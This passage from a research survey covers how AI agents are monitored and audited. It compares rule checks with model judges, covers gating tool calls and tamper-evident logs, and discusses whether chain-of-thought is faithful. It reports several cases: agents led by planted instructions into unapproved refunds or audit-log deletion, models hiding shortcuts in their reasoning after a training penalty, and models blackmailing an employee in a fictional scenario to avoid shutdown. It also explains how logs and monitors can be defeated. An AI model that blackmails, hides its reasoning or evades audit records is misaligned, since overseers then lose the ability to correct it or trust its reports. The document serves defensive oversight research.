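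Even small labelling models, combined with the logic, matched or beat the largest models working alone as judges. Giving the judges examples and a correct list of what was true at each step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty seems to be keeping track of order rather than recognising events. The comparison somewhat favours the logic, because the correct answers came from the same monitor, given perfect labels. The labelling models were 98–99% accurate on the science tasks but only 77–79% accurate on delivery planning.

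In a second experiment, models read invented traces and judged whether one event had eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a more complex rule with 16 alternative sequences. Accuracy on that rule also dropped as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. The models had no tools, so a newer judge that can write and run its own checking program might avoid much of the problem.

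Other studies of model judges are no more encouraging.

- Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, found that on bank-transfer logs longer than 30,000 tokens, standard judges rated honest runs as more suspicious than malicious ones.
- *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports that three judges, including the recent models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, missed between 53% and 75% of 484 missing constraints. In 74–81% of these misses, the judge had the necessary evidence in view.

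Fixed rules can't interpret text, so they can miss false statements or dangerous advice that leave no trace in the pattern of tool calls. On R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records in which much of the harm lies in the text, Kekatos and colleagues' five rules flagged only 24% of unsafe records and 16% of safe ones. Xiao and colleagues found 87% of the unsafe records with few false alarms, but they based their rules on the benchmark's own list of risks. Recognizing most of the unsafe records they missed required understanding the text.

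*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a language for writing temporal rules about tool calls, also compares a rule with a judge. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. The rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the full trace five times and decided whether the trace supported every claim in the answer.

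The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but they would agree on about 75% by chance, given that the rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge only 6.4%. The rule accepted more partly because it automatically passes any refusal, since a refusal contains no names to check. The judge can detect a wrong claim about a name even when the name appeared in the tool results. This comparison alone doesn't show which was right more often.

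A system can also combine rules and judges. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues describe a medical flight whose cargo field contains only the word "cargo", while the free text mentions ammunition. A text classifier can detect the mention of ammunition, a history rule can establish that the aircraft carries a protective medical marking, and a map check can show it crossing the front line. In their simulations, combining all three checks stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, whereas using only one or two let many through. These results may not carry over to real missions. A check that depends on a model's label is not fully deterministic, but an auditor can store the labels and repeat the rest exactly.

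### What fixed rules miss

#### Failures that nobody foresaw

*Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical limit on the share of attacks a fixed set of rules can catch. Suppose each attack follows one of several patterns, which make up shares p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ … of all attacks, and each rule recognises one pattern. Then n rules can catch at most a share p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ of the attacks. If attackers used 100 patterns equally often, eight rules would catch at most 8% of attacks.

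Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o-mini and tested them on attacks against eight models. The rules caught 75% of the attacks on a DeepSeek model but only 6% of those on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attacks took many more forms. New rules derived from the Gemini attacks did no better. The limit of eight rules doesn't fully explain that failure, since Zhang estimates that the best eight could have caught 27% of the Gemini attacks.

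The limit also depends on each rule describing one attack pattern. The refund rule doesn't describe an attack, so it catches an unapproved $480 refund whether the cause was a planted instruction, a misread order number or a bug. Rules that define legitimate actions should therefore work better against new attacks than rules copied from old attacks.

People still have to anticipate each action that needs a rule. The STAC chains included 136 that ended in actions outside Kekatos and colleagues' five classes, such as changes to spam filters or calendars. When Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a customer-service procedure, the rules caught 75% of them. Correcting the most influential fact that the checker read from the trace raised this only to 75.4%, so almost all the remaining failures were ones that no rule covered.

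#### Duties that leave no record

An agent can also break a rule by doing nothing. A check can detect this only if the trace records the event that created the duty. Suppose every complaint needs a reply, but the harness doesn't record complaints that arrive by phone. The check can't tell that those complaints need replies, so an agent can ignore all of them and still pass. If the trace is missing a required approval that was in fact given, the check makes the opposite error and flags an action that was allowed.

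#### Mistakes in the rules

People usually write policies in ordinary language, and turning them into formulas is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25–34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This is a single benchmark, the planning language differs from temporal logic, and the review rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low. But software can accept a formula that misstates the policy, so a person who knows the policy should review each one. Xiao and colleagues translate formulas back into ordinary language for this purpose.

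#### A consistent verdict that is consistently wrong

Kekatos and colleagues report that their own list of approval keywords originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge". The script looked for these letters anywhere in a tool's name, so it also matched "slack" and counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals. Each of these calls switched off all the later rules in its run.

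Correcting the error raised the share of attacks caught in the Slack tasks from 40% to 64%. A second correction stopped the script from treating read-only lookups as payments. Comparing several monitors wouldn't have revealed either mistake if they all used the same converted log, because its errors would have affected them all. After both corrections, the script still put only 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools into exactly the right class.

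A company can look for such errors by running the rules on traces whose correct verdicts it knows, including some that should fail. For the refund rule, it could test one trace with a genuine approval, one with an approval for the wrong order, and one with a tool name that merely resembles an approval.

#### Compliance without a correct result

Elkoussy and Perez score compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run follows:

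C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

Seven models attempted synthetic tasks that required up to 50 tool calls in a set order. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 for compliance but gave the right answer only 43% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but scored 0.74 for compliance, mostly because it made calls in the wrong order. Another company could choose different weights for the compliance score and score the same run differently.

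#### Cheap checks and apparent gains

Fixed rules take almost no time to run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model calls. The monitor made the agent decline to answer after repeated tool errors, or when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, but declining the same number of questions at random would have produced about 19 of those points, so the rules contributed only about four. Any test of a rule that stops an agent needs a comparison with stopping it equally often at random.

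### Blocking an action before it happens

A check that runs after step 5 can show that the refund broke the house rule, but by then the $480 has been paid. The same rule can instead run as a gate, which holds each tool call until the check has finished. Some rules can't work this way because they depend on later steps. A gate can stop an unapproved refund, but it can't check, when a refund is requested, whether the agent will write to the customer afterwards.

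Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every forbidden effect if four conditions hold:

1. Every action with an effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles one action at a time, so the history can't change between the check and the action.
3. The check rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the check itself, really does stop the action.

The refund agent would violate the first condition if it could also reach the payments service through a script. It would violate the fourth if the harness let refunds through whenever the check timed out.

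A gate must also distinguish attempted actions from those that took effect. Suppose the agent requests an unapproved refund, the gate refuses it, and a manager then approves the refund. A check for whether the agent has ever attempted an unapproved refund will correctly keep reporting a violation. If the gate relies on that check, it will also refuse the approved refund. Ferrando recommends that the gate check only whether the current request is allowed, while the audit log keeps a record of the failed attempt. Clearing the gate's memory after each refusal would be a mistake, because it might erase a genuine approval or the record that a manager withdrew one.

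Xiao and colleagues tested a gate on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure allows some of these tasks and forbids others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
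| Fixed rules as a gate | 90% | 98% |

The model judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as the rules did, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work. The test suits fixed rules unusually well because the benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form that converts directly into rules. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and the gate was developed from that company's software.

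Elkoussy and Perez got more mixed results with gates. One of their gates blocked a bad call with a warning but let the call through if the agent repeated it. A stricter gate ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance with no gate | Block and warn | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
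| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models. Three models had their lowest scores under the stricter gate, since an agent can't correct its mistakes after the run has ended.

Blocking individual actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the SOPBench results suggest the opposite. The difference may depend on how many of the possible routes the rules cover and on what the agent learns from a refusal. Xiao and colleagues' gate returns a message that names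 the broken rule and, where possible, the required next step.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can do harm. If a gate ended the refund run between steps 4 and 5, the customer would receive $480 with no explanation. The company should check the approval before the payment. If the approval doesn't match the order, the company should send the request to a manager so that the agent can continue once the manager answers.

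## Keeping the record intact and open to outside auditors

A fixed rule can give the wrong result if somebody edits the trace before the check. In the refund run, changing $480 to $48 in the entry for step 4 would put the refund under the $100 threshold, and the check would pass. An attacker or an employee could make that change, and an agent might damage its own record. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which planted text leads a model to request a database command that would delete the audit log.

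### Integrity, completeness and truth

| Property | Meaning | How the refund trace could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them | Somebody changes $480 to $48 |
| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | The agent issues another refund through a script that the recorder can't see |
| Truth | Each entry was correct when the recorder wrote it | The harness records an approval that no manager gave |

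A record can have integrity without being true or complete. If the harness logs an approval that was never given and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the record has integrity but is false. An entry can also be true and unchanged but lack a necessary field, such as the order that approval 42 covers. The usual techniques for securing logs protect only integrity.

### A hash chain over the five entries

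A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the refund trace has one entry for each step, the recorder hashes entry 1 and stores the result in entry 2, then hashes entry 2, including that stored value, and stores the result in entry 3, and so on. SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces 64-character hashes, but this table uses invented two-character ones.

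| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email | None | 3f |
| 2 | Looks up the order, $480 | 3f | a9 |
| 3 | Decides to refund | a9 | 71 |
| 4 | Refunds $480, approval 42 | 71 | c4 |
| 5 | Writes to the customer | c4 | 0e |

If somebody changes the amount in entry 4 to $48, its hash becomes, say, 5b. Entry 5 still contains c4, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

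But whoever changed entry 4 can also write 5b into entry 5. The hash of entry 5 then changes from 0e to d2, but no later entry contains the old hash, so the chain is consistent again. In a longer log, a program can recalculate all the later entries in moments. A chain alone therefore doesn't stop an operator who can rewrite the whole log.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still match. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which a signed chain revealed edits and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

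A digital signature makes a log harder to rewrite, since only someone with the secret key can sign the new entries. But the company that runs the agent often holds that key. Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels of protection: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A company with the key can rewrite even a signed log, so the scale could use a fifth level for logs whose latest hash is held by someone outside the company.

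An outside auditor who had kept the original final hash, 0e, would detect the change because the rewritten chain ends in d2. Storing a hash where the operator can't alter it is called anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents and acknowledges that only such an anchor can reveal a rewrite of the system's entire log.

### Merkle trees

An auditor checking entry 4 against the final hash of a chain also needs every later entry, and some of those may concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The recorder would build the tree for the five entries as follows.

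1. It hashes each entry, giving h₁ to h₅.
2. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get A, and h₃ and h₄ together to get B. Since h₅ has no partner, the recorder pairs it with a copy of itself to get C.
3. It hashes A and B together to get D, and C with a copy of itself to get E.
4. It hashes D and E together to get the root.

Changing entry 4 changes h₄, B, D and the root. To prove to a bank that entry 4 belongs to the log, the company sends the entry with h₃, A and E. The bank calculates h₄, B, D and the root, then compares this root with the anchored one, without seeing the other four entries.

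The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. A batch of 100 entries needs only seven extra hashes, and *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, already uses Merkle trees for billions of certificates.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and an outside anchor. The recorder stores eight fields for each event.

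| Field | Refund run, step 4 |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model's request to refund $480 under approval 42 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the request, their versions and verdicts |
| Human approval | The approver, what the approver saw, and when |
| Execution | The exact request to the payments service |
| Effects | The payment and the service's response |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the email and the order record |
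| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's code and the refund tool |
| Delegation provenance | Empty, since no other agent asked for the refund |

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field carry a signature tied to the specific action, so that a manager's signature for another order would fail the check. Named fields also make the log easier to search. In one synthetic incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry.

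The recorder groups events into epochs, usually of 100 events, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then links the epochs in a second chain:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, R_{t−1} is the value for the previous epoch, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The recorder publishes R_t and a link to the previous value on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. If the operator deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch no longer matches the value before it.

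Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions each in a synthetic log of 10,000 events.

| Tampering | Caught by the chain | Caught with Merkle trees added | Caught with the anchor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
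| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry holds its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because it already held that hash. Only the anchor can reveal a fork, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. There were no false alarms. The results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

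Recording takes a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch takes about 30 milliseconds, but this need not delay the agent. With epochs of 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, an attacker would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite events before the next anchor. Epochs of ten events would shorten this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

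Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim to guarantee a complete record. If the refund agent pays a customer through a script that bypasses the recorder, every hash will still match. They also warn that auditors can't trust entries written after an attacker takes over the recorder's machine. Anchoring protects only earlier entries. If the company loses the stored text of an event, the anchor can show that the log existed but can't restore the text.

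### Cheaper anchors

| Anchor | How it works | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses to change or delete saved hashes | Whoever controls the storage |
| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the hash and the time | The service |
| Transparency log | A separate append-only Merkle log records the hash | The log's operator, though auditors can check that the log hasn't forked |
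| Public blockchain | A public ledger records the hash | No single party, as long as the ledger stays available and unaltered |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the company and its auditor can agree on one in advance. The researchers recommend a blockchain for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on whom to trust. This seems sensible, but the researchers didn't test the alternatives.

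*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor must still trust the company if the company keeps its own append-only log. Timestamps alone don't solve this, because the company could have two versions of its log timestamped on the same evening and later produce whichever suits it. A transparency log would put both versions on record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric combines signatures, a timestamp and a separate Merkle log for each customer.

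AEGIS has no outside anchor in its published description. It checks each tool call before execution, holds risky ones for a person to review, and records the decisions in a hash chain signed with a separate key for each agent. Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in their own test suite and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, but they didn't test whether its log reveals tampering. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds covers the whole check, not just the logging. A call that bypasses AEGIS never reaches the log. (*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes an unrelated system for supercomputers that is also called AEGIS.)

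### Events that nobody recorded

Zhao proves that signing and chaining log entries cannot establish that the log is complete. Suppose the company claims that every refund above $100 in March had an approval. The agent may have issued three such refunds, all approved, or it may have also issued a fourth, unapproved one that was never logged. The log would be identical in both cases and would pass verification, so an auditor who has only the log can't confirm the claim.

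An auditor can disprove the claim that every refund was approved by finding one refund without an approval, provided that the list of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is harder because the auditor needs a second record that would show any missing refund, such as the payment provider's own statement. Even then, an extra refund on the statement might have come from an employee who used the same account as the agent. In a similar case with emails, Zhao leaves the verdict open until another record identifies the sender.

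*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a harness's own hash chain can reveal. The researchers added one to the coding tool aider, then made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence to the record in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the record was already wrong when aider hashed it.

Similar gaps occur without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps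 a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
|---|---|---|
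| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a separate ledger that the harness can't change. It logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was left out of the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or edited.

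With the rules fixed before the runs, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it flagged only tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that the check would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A stricter version of the check stopped this, though it also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

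A ledger of messages can contain false information. In one experiment, the harness changed the output of a failed test to a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger recorded the false output as a genuine message. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the log included the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. For the refund run, an auditor should similarly check with the payments service whether the money went out, rather than rely on the refund tool's message to the agent.

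The company could still rewrite a ledger that it runs itself. But if it uses a hosted model, the model provider may keep its own copies of the calls, which auditors can compare with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. Their study covers five coding harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer runs and other kinds of agent remain untested.

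### Full records and privacy

An auditor of the refund run needs the customer's email, the amount and the approval. The email may contain a name and an address, and the customer may have a legal right to have them erased. Deleting the entry would break the hash chain.

The usual solution is to put only hashes in the chain and store the encrypted text elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ*, the software clears the encrypted text after a set period but keeps the hashes and the decisions. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the system allowed a call, but nobody can recover the text.

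*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that goes further, forbidding raw inputs, outputs and tool arguments in audit records and storing hashes of them instead. The entry for step 4 would then show a call to `issue_refund` but neither the $480 nor approval 42. A rule checker would have to get those values from a separate store. If the company had deleted them, nobody could tell from the record whether the refund broke the house rule.

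Hashes also protect privacy less well than Sharif suggests. Someone who suspects a particular order number and amount can hash them and see whether the result matches, even though the hash itself can't be reversed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers, so that nobody without the key can check a guess this way.

Sharif's format erases an entry by replacing it with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's time, place in the chain and original hash, and gives a reason for the deletion. This is useful for honest erasure requests, but a company could remove an embarrassing entry the same way. An auditor who finds a tombstone at step 4 should ask to see the customer's request.

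The Agent Flight Recorder lets the company disclose individual events. It encrypts each event with a separate key derived from the key for that epoch, and it derives the epoch keys from one master secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. But anyone who obtains the epoch key, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in that epoch.

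Erasure is harder under this scheme because the company can use the epoch key to derive a deleted event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company must therefore destroy or replace the epoch key. By the same reasoning, it must also destroy or replace the master secret if that secret can regenerate the epoch key. Whether such erasure satisfies European data protection law depends partly on the remaining metadata, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

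### Who has to keep logs

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the clearest legal duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws can set a different period. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require the logs to be cryptographically protected.

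The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists sensitive uses covered by the first date, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that refunds shop orders is probably not subject to these duties, so its owner would keep such logs for other reasons.

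Two standards should eventually give more detail on logging, but neither was finished at the end of September. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage and that the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

Sharif's format is further from adoption. It is one person's draft, and the IETF's status page lists the March version as individual work with no publication stream. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027. For high-risk systems, it would require one entry before any action that moves money and another afterwards, and it recommends keeping records for 12 months. It is an unreliable guide to the law, because it still dates the EU duty to August 2026 and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

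For deployments with stronger identity checks, Sharif also recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log, arguing that such a component has no incentive to alter it. That argument is weak if the same company runs both the agent and the component.

Another IETF draft proposes an architecture that would link a user's intent to the delegation, authorisation and execution of an action. The *AI Identity Management System*, a draft from an IETF working group, requires tamper-evident audit records. But according to Zhao, its minimum fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still omit who received the $480. Zhao recommends that such guidance require companies to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's.

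## Understanding an agent's reasons from its trace

Even a complete and unaltered log of the refund run may not show why the model decided to pay at step 3. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. A supervisor can look for a reason in that text if it is available, ask the agent afterwards, or check what the harness gave the agent to read. These three sources may suggest different reasons.

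### Three accounts of one refund

Suppose the company has all three for the $480 refund.

| Account | Who writes it, and when | What it offers as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model, before it calls `issue_refund` | The parcel arrived damaged, so a full refund is fair |
| Later explanation | The model, when the supervisor asks the next day | A manager approved the refund |
| Recorded inputs and permissions | The harness, during the run | An email from an outside sender, the order record, and approval 42 for another order |

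The planted instruction appears only in the last row, inside the email, and nothing there marks it as the reason. But if the company has run the experiment described earlier, it knows that most of these refunds depended on the instruction, even though neither of the model's explanations mentions it.

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what caused the choice, whether or not the reason is true. The parcel may have arrived damaged, but giving that as the reason is unfaithful if the damage made no difference to the decision. If the model misread approval 42 as covering this order, wrote that down and paid because of it, its reasoning would be faithful but mistaken.

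An explanation the agent gives after the fact is usually the weakest evidence of its reasons. When the supervisor asks for one, the model reads whatever history the harness supplies and writes a plausible answer, which a different model could also do from the same history. The harness's record contains no explanation that could be unfaithful, but it can rule out some reasons. For example, the agent can't have relied on a document that never reached it.

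### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

An influence can shape a model's reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens, using multiple-choice questions and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they found one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

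They then cut that reasoning off after each sentence in turn, placed each fragment after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. Longer fragments led to the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. The hint seems to have affected the answer through many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check, each of which reads like ordinary reasoning.

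Because the researchers picked out reasoning that omitted the hint, the experiment doesn't measure how common such omissions are. The model is also small and old. But the result matters for anyone who tests a run by changing it. Suppose an engineer deletes the planted instruction from the email but keeps the reasoning the model had already written. The agent may still issue the refund, because the instruction influenced that reasoning, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the instruction had no effect. To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to rerun the agent from a point before the reasoning begins.

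Macar and colleagues also gave a small Qwen model identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity when they make such decisions, but the reasoning still helped to explain the bias. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and the name affected how often the model wrote particular kinds of sentence. Finding this took 500 reasoning traces for each combination of CV and name. A supervisor reading a single trace would see only a reasonable worry that the applicant was overqualified.

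### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

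A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The problem may not be limited to Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on a document Anthropic published in August, devotes a section to how far Anthropic exposed written reasoning to grading pressure. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the finished model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

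If a company upgrades its refund agent and then finds fewer mentions of misbehavior in the agent's reasoning, it can't tell whether the agent misbehaves less or just mentions it less often. Fixed rules about the agent's actions help because they don't depend on what the reasoning includes.

### Testing whether a written sentence mattered

When the agent does state a reason, an engineer can test whether that sentence made any difference. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that resamples single sentences of reasoning instead of whole steps of a run.

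1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and count the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence, and let the model write a new sentence and finish, again 100 times.
3. Set aside the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one, since they don't test its absence.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the sentence and q(a) is its probability without it, the importance of the sentence is

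D = Σ q(a) ln(q(a) ÷ p(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Suppose the refund agent pays in 90% of continuations after writing "approval 42 covers this order", but in only 40% when it writes something else at that point. The importance of that sentence is 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.75. If replacing a sentence about the customer's long wait lowers the payment rate only from 90% to 88%, that sentence's importance is about 0.002.

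Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 reasoning traces on ten hard maths problems. Half of the traces ended in a wrong answer. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, for instance by going back to an earlier step, had the most influence, and calculations had less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and requires an immediate answer, gives nearly the opposite result, with calculations appearing to matter most. But the model might have done the same calculation anyway, because an earlier plan already called for it. In the refund run, the older method could make a sentence that works out the amount look important even though the decision to pay came earlier.

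#### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea in it. If the engineer cuts "approval 42 covers this order", the model may write "a manager has already agreed to this" three sentences later, and the deleted sentence will seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample the rest of the reasoning until the idea no longer appears in it. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure its importance only on continuations without the idea.

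The researchers used this to study a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Some of the reasoning contained striking statements about self-preservation, including one that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations. These statements were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences in which the model planned the blackmail.

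Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes. The experiment supports this conclusion about the statements themselves, but it is weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive. The threat of shutdown was still in the prompt after the statements were gone, and it could have influenced the model without being mentioned in the trace. An overseer should be as careful with a sentence that suggests a bad motive as with a reassuring one.

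#### Edits that the model ignores

An engineer can type a sentence into the reasoning, such as "I should check the house rule first," instead of resampling, but if the edit has no effect, that doesn't show the idea was irrelevant. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences of the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other reasoning, had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Inserted text often didn't fit what came before, and the model ignored it or soon wrote over it.

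The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one this way would take 14,400 continuations before any repeats. Like resampling whole steps, the method finds no effect when the agent makes the same decision every time.

### Text and computation

Resampling shows whether a written sentence changed the outcome, but not how the network used that sentence. Researchers who trace computation inside a network usually study a single forward pass, in which the model's layers turn the text so far into a prediction of the next token. The pieces of reasoning in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, and each token came from its own forward pass and became input for the next. An explanation of one pass may do little to explain why a plan in the second paragraph led to a refund in the tenth.

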